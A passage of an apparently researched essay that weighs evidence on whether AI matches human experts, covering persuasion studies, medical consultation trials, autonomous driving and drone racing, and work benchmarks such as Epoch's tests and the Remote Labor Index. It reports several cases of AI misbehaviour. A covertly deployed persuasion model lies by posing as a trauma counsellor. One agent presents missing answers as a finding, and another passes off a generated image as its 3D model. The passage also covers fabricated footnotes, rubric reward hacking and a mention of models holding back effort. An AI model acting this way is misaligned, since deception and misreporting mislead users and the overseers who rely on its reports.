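In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI wins in persuasion experiments but argues that it has had little effect outside them. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what he would expect if the advertisements had worked. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence campaigns that used its models, in which none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they spread.

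This evidence is weaker than it looks. The polling error reveals little about how persuasive a chatbot is, because an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation and many things besides advertising affect an election. The influence campaigns mostly posted messages for strangers to read, and they used models that are now old. The texting figures are the most relevant, but without a reply rate for human texters they can't show that people would have done better. An hour is also a very long text conversation with a political campaign, four times as long as the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

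Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. His definition of persuasion is much broader than the one used in the experiments and includes building relationships, capturing attention and deceiving people. He also suggests that experiments sometimes understate what AI can do. When OpenAI's contractors rated written arguments by GPT-4o, they placed it at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the model on the Reddit forum that OpenAI's test had imitated, it reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds, partly by lying, such as by posing as a trauma counsellor.

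A field experiment provides better evidence about ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot, had people use it for a month, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group used the normal chatbot. The third group also used the normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

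The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for the eight weeks of covert argument. Covert argument was rare. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, only 60% of the group ever had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain the result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also short. A typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income had about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

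Velez and colleagues didn't include human persuaders, who would also struggle to change anyone's mind with an occasional aside. Their results suggest that AI is skilled at persuading people in a full conversation, but that such conversations seldom happen by themselves. Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks winning attention is the harder part.

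An invented example shows how much getting a reply matters. Suppose a chatbot texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and it persuades 13% of those who reply. It wins about 220 people. A human team that is half as persuasive but gets three times as many replies wins about 330.

Defenders of AI can argue that it makes up for low response rates with volume. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign's chatbots can hold thousands of conversations in a day. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning. But they also found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand.

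Getting a stranger to listen is part of a canvasser's expertise, but the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had already agreed to talk. The experiments show that AI outperforms experts in text chats with willing strangers. Nobody has shown that it outperforms them at the whole job, though Tadepalli's evidence doesn't show that it does worse.

### Medical consultations by text and video

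A consultation is harder to score than a political chat, because the physician has to find out what is wrong while keeping the patient's trust. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google system trained for medical dialogue. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text, in random order and without knowing which was which.

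AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the primary care physicians'. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 qualities, and the patient actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The primary care physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat, so they may do better in their normal setting.

Tu and colleagues also tried to find out where AMIE's advantage came from by having it make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It did about as well with these as with its own consultations, and better than the physicians who had held them. AMIE was therefore better than the physicians at interpreting what patients said, but only about as good at getting information from them in live conversation.

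A video consultation includes sights and sounds that a text chat leaves out, and it allows less time to think. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested an earlier Google video system in 120 simulated consultations, with junior hospital doctors playing the patients. The system matched primary care physicians in deciding how urgent a case was, but the physicians did better overall on the points specific to each case, and the system was weaker at physical examination.

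Three months later, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, reported that a video version of AMIE had caught up. It divides the work between three AI agents:

- The talker answers the patient quickly, using little computation and only the last five seconds of video.
- The planner keeps track of possible diagnoses and what to ask next, and reasons at length no more than once every ten seconds.
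- The perception agent watches longer stretches of video and keeps a list of signs such as a cough.

The talker doesn't wait for the other two. It uses their latest conclusions, which may be a few seconds out of date.

Ten physicians and the AI system AMIE each took on 100 scenarios with professional actors playing patients. Twenty other physicians rated AMIE at least as good as the ten physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, treatment planning and physical examination. The actors preferred AMIE's explanations but thought the physicians built better rapport, even though the physicians had to keep their cameras off to match AMIE, which doesn't appear on video.

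Some features of the study favoured AMIE. After each call, it could write several drafts of its diagnosis and plan and combine them, so that part of the test wasn't live. The scenarios left out children and skin conditions, and actors can imitate a limp but not an ill patient's skin colour. AMIE still had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotion and rapid movements.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients, who are less predictable than actors. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%.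 Graders who didn't know whether AMIE or a physician had produced the diagnoses and plans rated the two about equally overall, but found the physicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinic gave the physicians AMIE's transcript and list before the appointment, so the comparison wasn't independent, though some physicians didn't read them. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the answer used to score it. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health complaints. It is good evidence that AMIE can question real patients under supervision, but weaker evidence that AMIE matches their doctors.

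Two large randomised trials measured effects on care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared 2,069 patients who did or didn't talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. When patients used the chatbot on their own, the specialist's consultation lasted 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4, and specialists rated the coordination of care much more highly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenya, a language model advised clinicians but didn't talk to patients. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the advice and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the result slightly favoured the AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither trial compared an AI working alone with a clinician working alone.

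### Driving, drone racing and surgery

Drivers sometimes have only a fraction of a second to decide what to do. By January 2025, Waymo's cars had covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's researchers reported that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

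That comparison is with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it doesn't show that the cars match a careful professional. It also provides little evidence about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance Waymo had covered.

Drone racing compares AI with the best human pilots. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that their autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots, who had a week to practise on the course. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former champions in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. Speed matters here too, since Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds and expert pilots take about 220. Nobody slowed Swift's reactions to test whether it also chose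 better lines through the course, though there would be little reason to do so in a race.

Surgical robots have a shorter record. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a person controlling it. It completed all 17 steps every time, though more slowly than a surgeon. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%. The organs had also already been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing.

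These are all specialised systems. Engineers trained Swift to fly a particular course, and its skill would be useless for driving a car or reading a scan. Such results show that machines can make expert decisions under severe time pressure, but they are weak evidence that one general system could do so across many fields. The persuasion experiments and the Boston study are more informative on that question because they used general models. The AI persuaders were ordinary models with written instructions. The version of AMIE that talked to real patients in Boston ran on a general Gemini model with no extra medical training, unlike the version in the *Nature* study, which was specially trained in medical conversation.

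## Whole jobs, where the task must first be worked out

Experts at work rarely get requests as complete as those in GDPval. A manager may say only that sales in the north have fallen and ask why. The analyst has to find the figures, work out which to trust, and decide which of several possible causes is worth a week's investigation. The analyst also has to notice when a surprising result comes from a spreadsheet mistake, and judge when the work is finished. An AI system could therefore do every fully specified task as well as an expert and still fail at the expert's job.

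### Finding the context

Testers can separately measure how well an AI finds the context it needs for a task. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, gives AI agents office work in simulated business software. *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on another test of AI agents, describes AutomationBench as 600 public workflows across 47 simulated applications, with misleading records planted among the useful ones.

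In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent has to update the record of a €120,000 deal with Meridian Corp and notify the right colleagues. The customer database also holds deals with Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation, and an agent that changes the wrong record fails. One spreadsheet gives two exchange rates, and the agent must use the newer one, 1.30, to get the correct value of $156,000. Another lists the customer as mid-sized in December and as a large enterprise in January. The rule about whom to notify is in an email that the request doesn't mention. The rule adds another recipient if the customer has a serious support case open, and that case is filed under the parent company. Six automatic checks then test whether the final records are right.

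An agent that finds all this needs little further judgment, because the company's policy determines what to do. A program can therefore grade the result. Such a program cannot assess whether a chart conveys its intended point or whether an experiment is worth running, so testing those decisions requires people who know the work.

### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his organisation, and they failed all three (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). One agent rebuilt a website for exploring an economic model with over forty parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, but after about forty comments it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI web browser, copied the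 text of another article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

That last job is tedious rather than difficult, and usually takes Ho about two hours. AI has since become better at operating software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of that skill, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Ho doubts that an AI system would replace him even if it could do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever it still couldn't do. For example, Epoch's staff write questions before podcast interviews. If AI wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups during the recording.

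Hong, Burnham and Bye expanded the experiment in October (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the experiment's design. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

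Hong and colleagues scored the work with a rubric, a written list of the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a human had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, yet its chart was too crowded to communicate much, while an Epoch designer with the same task made a clean, simple one.

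GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment that tested other models. It set the limit on the length of their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher would suspect the settings first. A reader who had only Astra's report might have believed the finding, since the error was in the design of the experiment.

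The 65% is a rough figure because it comes from a single attempt at each of 11 tasks from one small research organisation. The standard is also demanding for a first attempt. Ho usually gets many comments from colleagues on his own drafts, and a new employee who couldn't ask questions would often have to revise too. But the chart and the pilot experiment were failures of judgment that feedback on wording wouldn't have fixed. Scores can also understate ability if a model holds back effort.

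Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. If they had kept it as a twelfth task with full marks, a 65% average would have risen only to about 68%, but the number of tasks that AI could take over would have gone from none to one. Testers who drop each task once AI can do it will keep finding that AI can't do the remaining tasks, even as it takes over more of the job.

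Hong repeated the test in November with six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of AI benchmarks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

Epoch has also tested agents on a complete research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model learns from its own previous mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's performance gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", which suggests that Astra's misplaced confidence in its pilot experiment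 was not unusual.

A single technique is a narrow comparison and hard to match. The human researchers published the technique because it worked, whereas many research ideas fail. A competent researcher with one attempt might also have fallen well short of it.

### The Remote Labor Index

Epoch's studies cover one employer. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects from many fields, including architecture, graphic design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the current version. Each project comes with the client's brief and files, and the work that a paid professional delivered. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The score, called the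 automation rate, is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Another supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An agent has up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications. The center usually allowed $50 of AI use per project, but allowed $150 for Claude Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

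The best agent's score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent's model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports the November score, along with scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article says there were 240 projects. With that many, the 95% interval is about 11% to 21% for Fable 5 and 35% to 48% for Fable 5.2, so chance can't explain the rise.

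Clients would still reject most of the AI's work. But a second professional given the same brief would also sometimes do worse than the first, so AI could match freelancers while scoring below 100% on the index. Finding out how far below would require giving the same briefs to a second group of professionals.

An agent has to plan a whole commission and carry it out in professional software, but it starts only after a client has decided what to buy and written a brief. Before that, a client may want an architect's advice on whether the bathroom is worth redesigning at all.

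Checking this kind of work takes skill. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that supposedly showed its 3D model of the redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and malformed, which an evaluator could discover only by opening and inspecting it.

The center built an automated judge to do such inspections and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human evaluators'. When tested on two newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.33%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help to track progress, but it would have made AI look two to three times as successful as it was. The center attributes this to the judge having the same difficulty with professional software as the agents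 it assesses.

The same weakness makes it harder for an agent to judge when its own work is finished. The center found that agents tend to overrate their work, so it added a second agent as a critic. The critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. This improved the results, but a critic that can't see what is wrong with a 3D model will still approve it.

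### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) presents a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, that covers a wider range of occupations. It has over 1,000 long tasks, which more than 250 industry experts helped to develop. The tasks span 55 subfields in 13 groups of industries, chosen using the US government's classification of occupations. A tester can verify the result of every task.

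The latest reported scores are from the summer of 2026. In June, GPT-5.5 led with a pass rate of 24.0%, and Claude Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’: AI models score below 25% on job tasks* (2026) also reported scores below 25%. On the hardest group of tasks, agents fully passed less than 1% on average.

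These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November, so the newest models would probably do better here too. The two benchmarks rank models differently. GPT-5.5 finished slightly ahead of Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam but scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 scored 15.8%. So which model comes closer to matching a professional depends on the kind of work, and perhaps on the software and budget testers give it.

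Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, extend their criticism of GDPval's choice of occupations to this benchmark. But broad coverage is an advantage when testing whether AI can match experts in every field. A different limitation of Agents' Last Exam is that its tasks need verifiable results. It leaves out physical industries and much of the work whose quality only an informed person can assess.

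### How high scores and low acceptance can coexist

An invented example shows why an agent can do most of a job well and still have most of its work rejected. Suppose a client accepts a job only if it meets 20 points, such as using the right figures and answering the question the client asked. An agent meets each point 95% of the time, and its success on one point has no effect on its success on the others. The chance that it meets all 20 is:

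0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent scores 95% on the rubric, but the client accepts only about 36% of its jobs. Small changes in the first number then produce large changes in the second:

| Chance of meeting each point | Points met on average (of 20) | Jobs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13 | 0.02% |
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 98% | 19.6 | 67% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

When an agent's accuracy on each point rises from 65% to 80%, the client hardly notices, because nearly every job still has something wrong with it. A rise from 90% to 95% triples the share of accepted jobs. If an agent that began at 95% learned to catch and repair half of its mistakes, it would reach 97.5%, and the client would accept 60% of its jobs instead of 36%.

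The number of requirements matters as well. With six checks, as in Zapier's example, an agent that passes each one 95% of the time would pass all six 74% of the time. *ShellBench* mentions another benchmark, MKA, which grades 200 professional tasks on 14,284 pass-or-fail criteria, or about 71 per task. At the same 95% rate, an agent would meet all 71 on fewer than 3% of tasks. This calculation is too strict for most jobs, because MKA weights some criteria more than others and a real client would overlook many small faults.

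If every project on the Remote Labor Index had 20 such points, the best scores of 2.5%, 15.8% and 41.3% would correspond to meeting each point about 83%, 91% and 96% of the time. A fairly steady improvement in the quality of the work could therefore produce the sudden rise in accepted projects. This could also explain why users may see little difference between two models with very different scores. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high on the index, but in the 20-point example it would only have to meet each point about 96% of the time instead of 92%.

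Real mistakes are not independent, however, because an agent that misunderstands a brief will miss many points at once. Suppose it meets all 20 points on nine jobs out of ten and only 10 points on the tenth. Its average is still 95%, but the client accepts 90% of its jobs. Testers can't tell from a rubric average alone how many jobs a client would accept, so they should report the acceptance rate as well.

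Some points may also be much harder than others. Suppose an agent meets each of 19 points 99.9% of the time but gets the twentieth, which requires real judgment, right only 10% of the time. Its average is again about 95%, but the client accepts only about 10% of its jobs. The acceptance rate would rise roughly in step with the agent's judgment on the twentieth point, and improving on the other 19 would barely change it.

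The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that no single missing ability was holding agents back on most freelance projects. At Epoch, however, the models may have earned their points on the easier parts of the rubric, as Hong and colleagues suspect, and newer models still failed to meet the standard in November. This would happen if a few decisions about what to test or what to leave out of a chart are much harder for AI than the rest of the work.

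The length of a job is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. On GDPval, AI's win rates fell as tasks took experts longer, which is what we would expect from the 20-point example if longer jobs had more requirements. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed level or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

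### Uneven ability and failures of taste

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave Claude Fable 5.2 several open-ended projects before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes the result as "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, since using a computer is only part of those jobs. He calls what Fable 5.2 has achieved "Jagged AGI" because it equals experts at much of this work but falls well behind them in places that are hard to predict.

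Mollick told the model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, and left almost everything else open. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan by the end of a semester. He stopped before the business opened, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them enough in return. The experiment therefore shows that the model could choose and plan a project, but didn't test whether it could run one.

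The clearest failures of taste came when Mollick asked the model for a fun, engaging website that recreated a famously punishing literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941. The first version was an accurate fifteen-week course with tests, but Mollick called it "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next was a childish game in which visitors rang bells. When he asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident readings that took no account of what Auden had said about the poems. It fixed each problem within minutes, but Mollick had to point out each one.

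Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, his instructions or a difference in taste. Any of these could explain the bell-ringing game, since some people might enjoy it. The first version is harder to excuse, because he had asked for something fun and got a course with tests. His account is one person's impression of a few projects, and he knew a machine had done the work. But it fits what happened at Epoch, where Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of good ones.

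An employer can tolerate mistakes like these in a new employee who learns from being corrected. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* describes a test of whether AI models learn from experience, in which they repeatedly play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers. Epoch found little evidence that they do. One board game can't settle how well models would learn an office job, and newer models may do better, but if a model doesn't retain corrections, somebody would have to notice the same lapse of taste on every new project.

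## Whether the results will extend to every field

The tests so far cover only part of experts' work, and many fields have no good test. Whether AI will match experts on the untested work depends partly on how models learn judgment. Every training method needs a signal that separates good work from bad, and some fields provide a much better one than others.

### How models acquire judgment

A model first learns by imitation, predicting the next word of existing documents and then reproducing good answers to sample questions. To learn expert work this way, it needs a record of that work. Lawyers, physicians and programmers have written down much of theirs, but a hospice nurse's conversation with a family or a diplomat's private negotiation usually leaves little to imitate.

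Developers also train models on people's preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The model being trained then writes many answers, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call learning from scored attempts reinforcement learning. Experts don't have to explain their choices, so preferences can convey tacit knowledge, but the experts must recognise better work when they see it. Their choices are a weak guide where they often disagree, as they do about research proposals, and are misleading where they share a mistake.

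On checkable tasks, a program can score the model by comparing its final answer with the right one, or by running tests on its code, and awarding 1 or 0. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that practised on 1,700 coding tasks built by experts. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Editing and diplomacy have no comparable scoring program, and the results of teaching appear years later and have many other causes.

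A yes-or-no reward also teaches little when a task is far too hard. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the chance of a wasted group, where G is the number of attempts and p is the chance that each succeeds:

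p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. If the chance is 1%, this happens 92% of the time, so a model can hardly begin to learn a judgment that it almost never gets right.

Rubrics offer partial credit. Experts, or a model working from experts' answers, write a list of points for each question. Another model checks which points an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weight of those points divided by the total weight. Rubrics work poorly when experts can't put the most important quality into words, or when the judge can't detect it, as when an automated judge accepted crude 3D models on the Remote Labor Index.

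*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these signals by training a small model to give medical advice and testing it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A judge model's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A judge model's overall mark, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
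| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics did best, but the test also used rubrics, so the scores may partly reflect practice at satisfying checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model against medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

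The main cause was how the rubric added up points. A reminder to drink water could earn as much as the right decision about urgency, and is much easier to produce. When the researchers grouped related points and gave credit only if an answer met every point in the group, the second score recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. Models did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but other judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers.

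A better judge doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), leading models that judged medical answers by a rubric preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, judges of the same kind preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

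Tasks with checkable answers provide the most reliable signal and the easiest to obtain, so much depends on whether skill gained on them carries over to open-ended tasks. Tadepalli, who compared persuasion in experiments with persuasion outside them, calls this the critical question about AI today.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the results will extend to other fields. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from maths competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He gave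 a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of his remaining doubt concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Patel objected that if models generalised well, it wouldn't matter so much whether a task was verifiable. He had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that a learner with human-like ability wouldn't need the practice environments that a whole industry builds to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Amodei replied that such training is meant to provide variety, so that models learn to handle tasks they have never practised.

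Success at a task such as writing is weak evidence that AI will match experts in every field. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly. Tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed are harder, because training on human approval teaches a model to produce work whose mistakes people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, focus mainly on AI safety research, but the same difficulty would arise in any field with poor feedback.

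In controlled experiments, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one small model on maths alone and measured how its scores changed on other tasks (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Reinforcement learning raised its average on other reasoning tests, such as science questions and coding, from about 30% to 51%, and its average on tests that need little reasoning from 46% to 53%. Training it to imitate another model's worked solutions also improved its reasoning, but cut its average on the tests that need little reasoning to 29% or less.

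These results show that training on checkable tasks can help with other tasks, but those in the second group of tests, such as answering questions about a passage and following formatting instructions, aren't close to expert judgment. One of the four tests also accounted for 60% of the gain. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that maths training with reinforcement learning preserved a model's other skills but improved them only a little.

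Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, gave copies of a small model 5,000 questions each, varying the questions and the reward between copies. The copies then answered everyday requests, and a larger model compared their answers with those of a standard baseline model.

| Training | Maths score | Wins on AlpacaEval 2 | Wins on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
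| Maths questions, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Half maths and half chat, reward model | 78.6% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat questions, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Yin and colleagues emphasise how far training with checked answers falls short on open-ended requests. An existing model that had practised on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects did no better, winning 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard. But the table also supports Amodei's view. Maths training alone produced 45% of the improvement from chat training on AlpacaEval 2, and 71% on Arena-Hard. Some of this gain may just come from learning to give an orderly answer, since the untrained model had little practice at answering requests.

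Training on checkable tasks therefore transfers only partly to other tasks in small models, and neither experiment tested professional judgment. Evidence from larger models also suggests that transfer is incomplete. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by testing models on questions such as whether a method will reach a given result by a given date. Agents' success on *TheoPhysEval*, compared with models' weak results on *TASTE*, supports the same conclusion.

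Developers don't have to rely on transfer alone, however, since the model that practised on both maths and chat kept most of the benefits of each. It is harder to know what will happen in fields where experts can't provide a reliable signal either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure transfer to a task that nobody can evaluate.

### The case that every field will follow

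General models have improved across many fields at once. Scores on GDPval's 44 occupations, for example, rose steeply between 2025 and 2026. The training methods are general too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes models that were trained on expert-written rubrics and improved on benchmarks that were not part of their training. This held for small models and for ones over 50 times as large.

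Training AI is also starting to require less work from experts, though it still requires some. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, which a model used to score rewrites for about 79,000 questions during training. Combining these scores with an automatic measure of the search results improved the ranking of the results by up to 6.7% compared with a yes-or-no reward. Rewriting a search query for a general-knowledge question is much easier than giving financial advice, so the method may not work as well in harder fields. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as rubrics that people wrote, but rubrics it wrote without those answers worked less well.

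Goldfarb and colleagues, who turned interviews with experts into automated judges of news answers, say that each new field needs its own experts and standards. Paying for 1,000 hours of experts' time in each of 800 occupations, at $200 an hour, would cost $160 million, which a large AI company could afford. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle in fields where experts can give reliable feedback.

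Optimists can add that nothing known in physics or mathematics puts any field permanently out of AI's reach. The brain is a physical system that produces expert judgment. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI can never match experts in some field, but it doesn't help predict when AI will succeed.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

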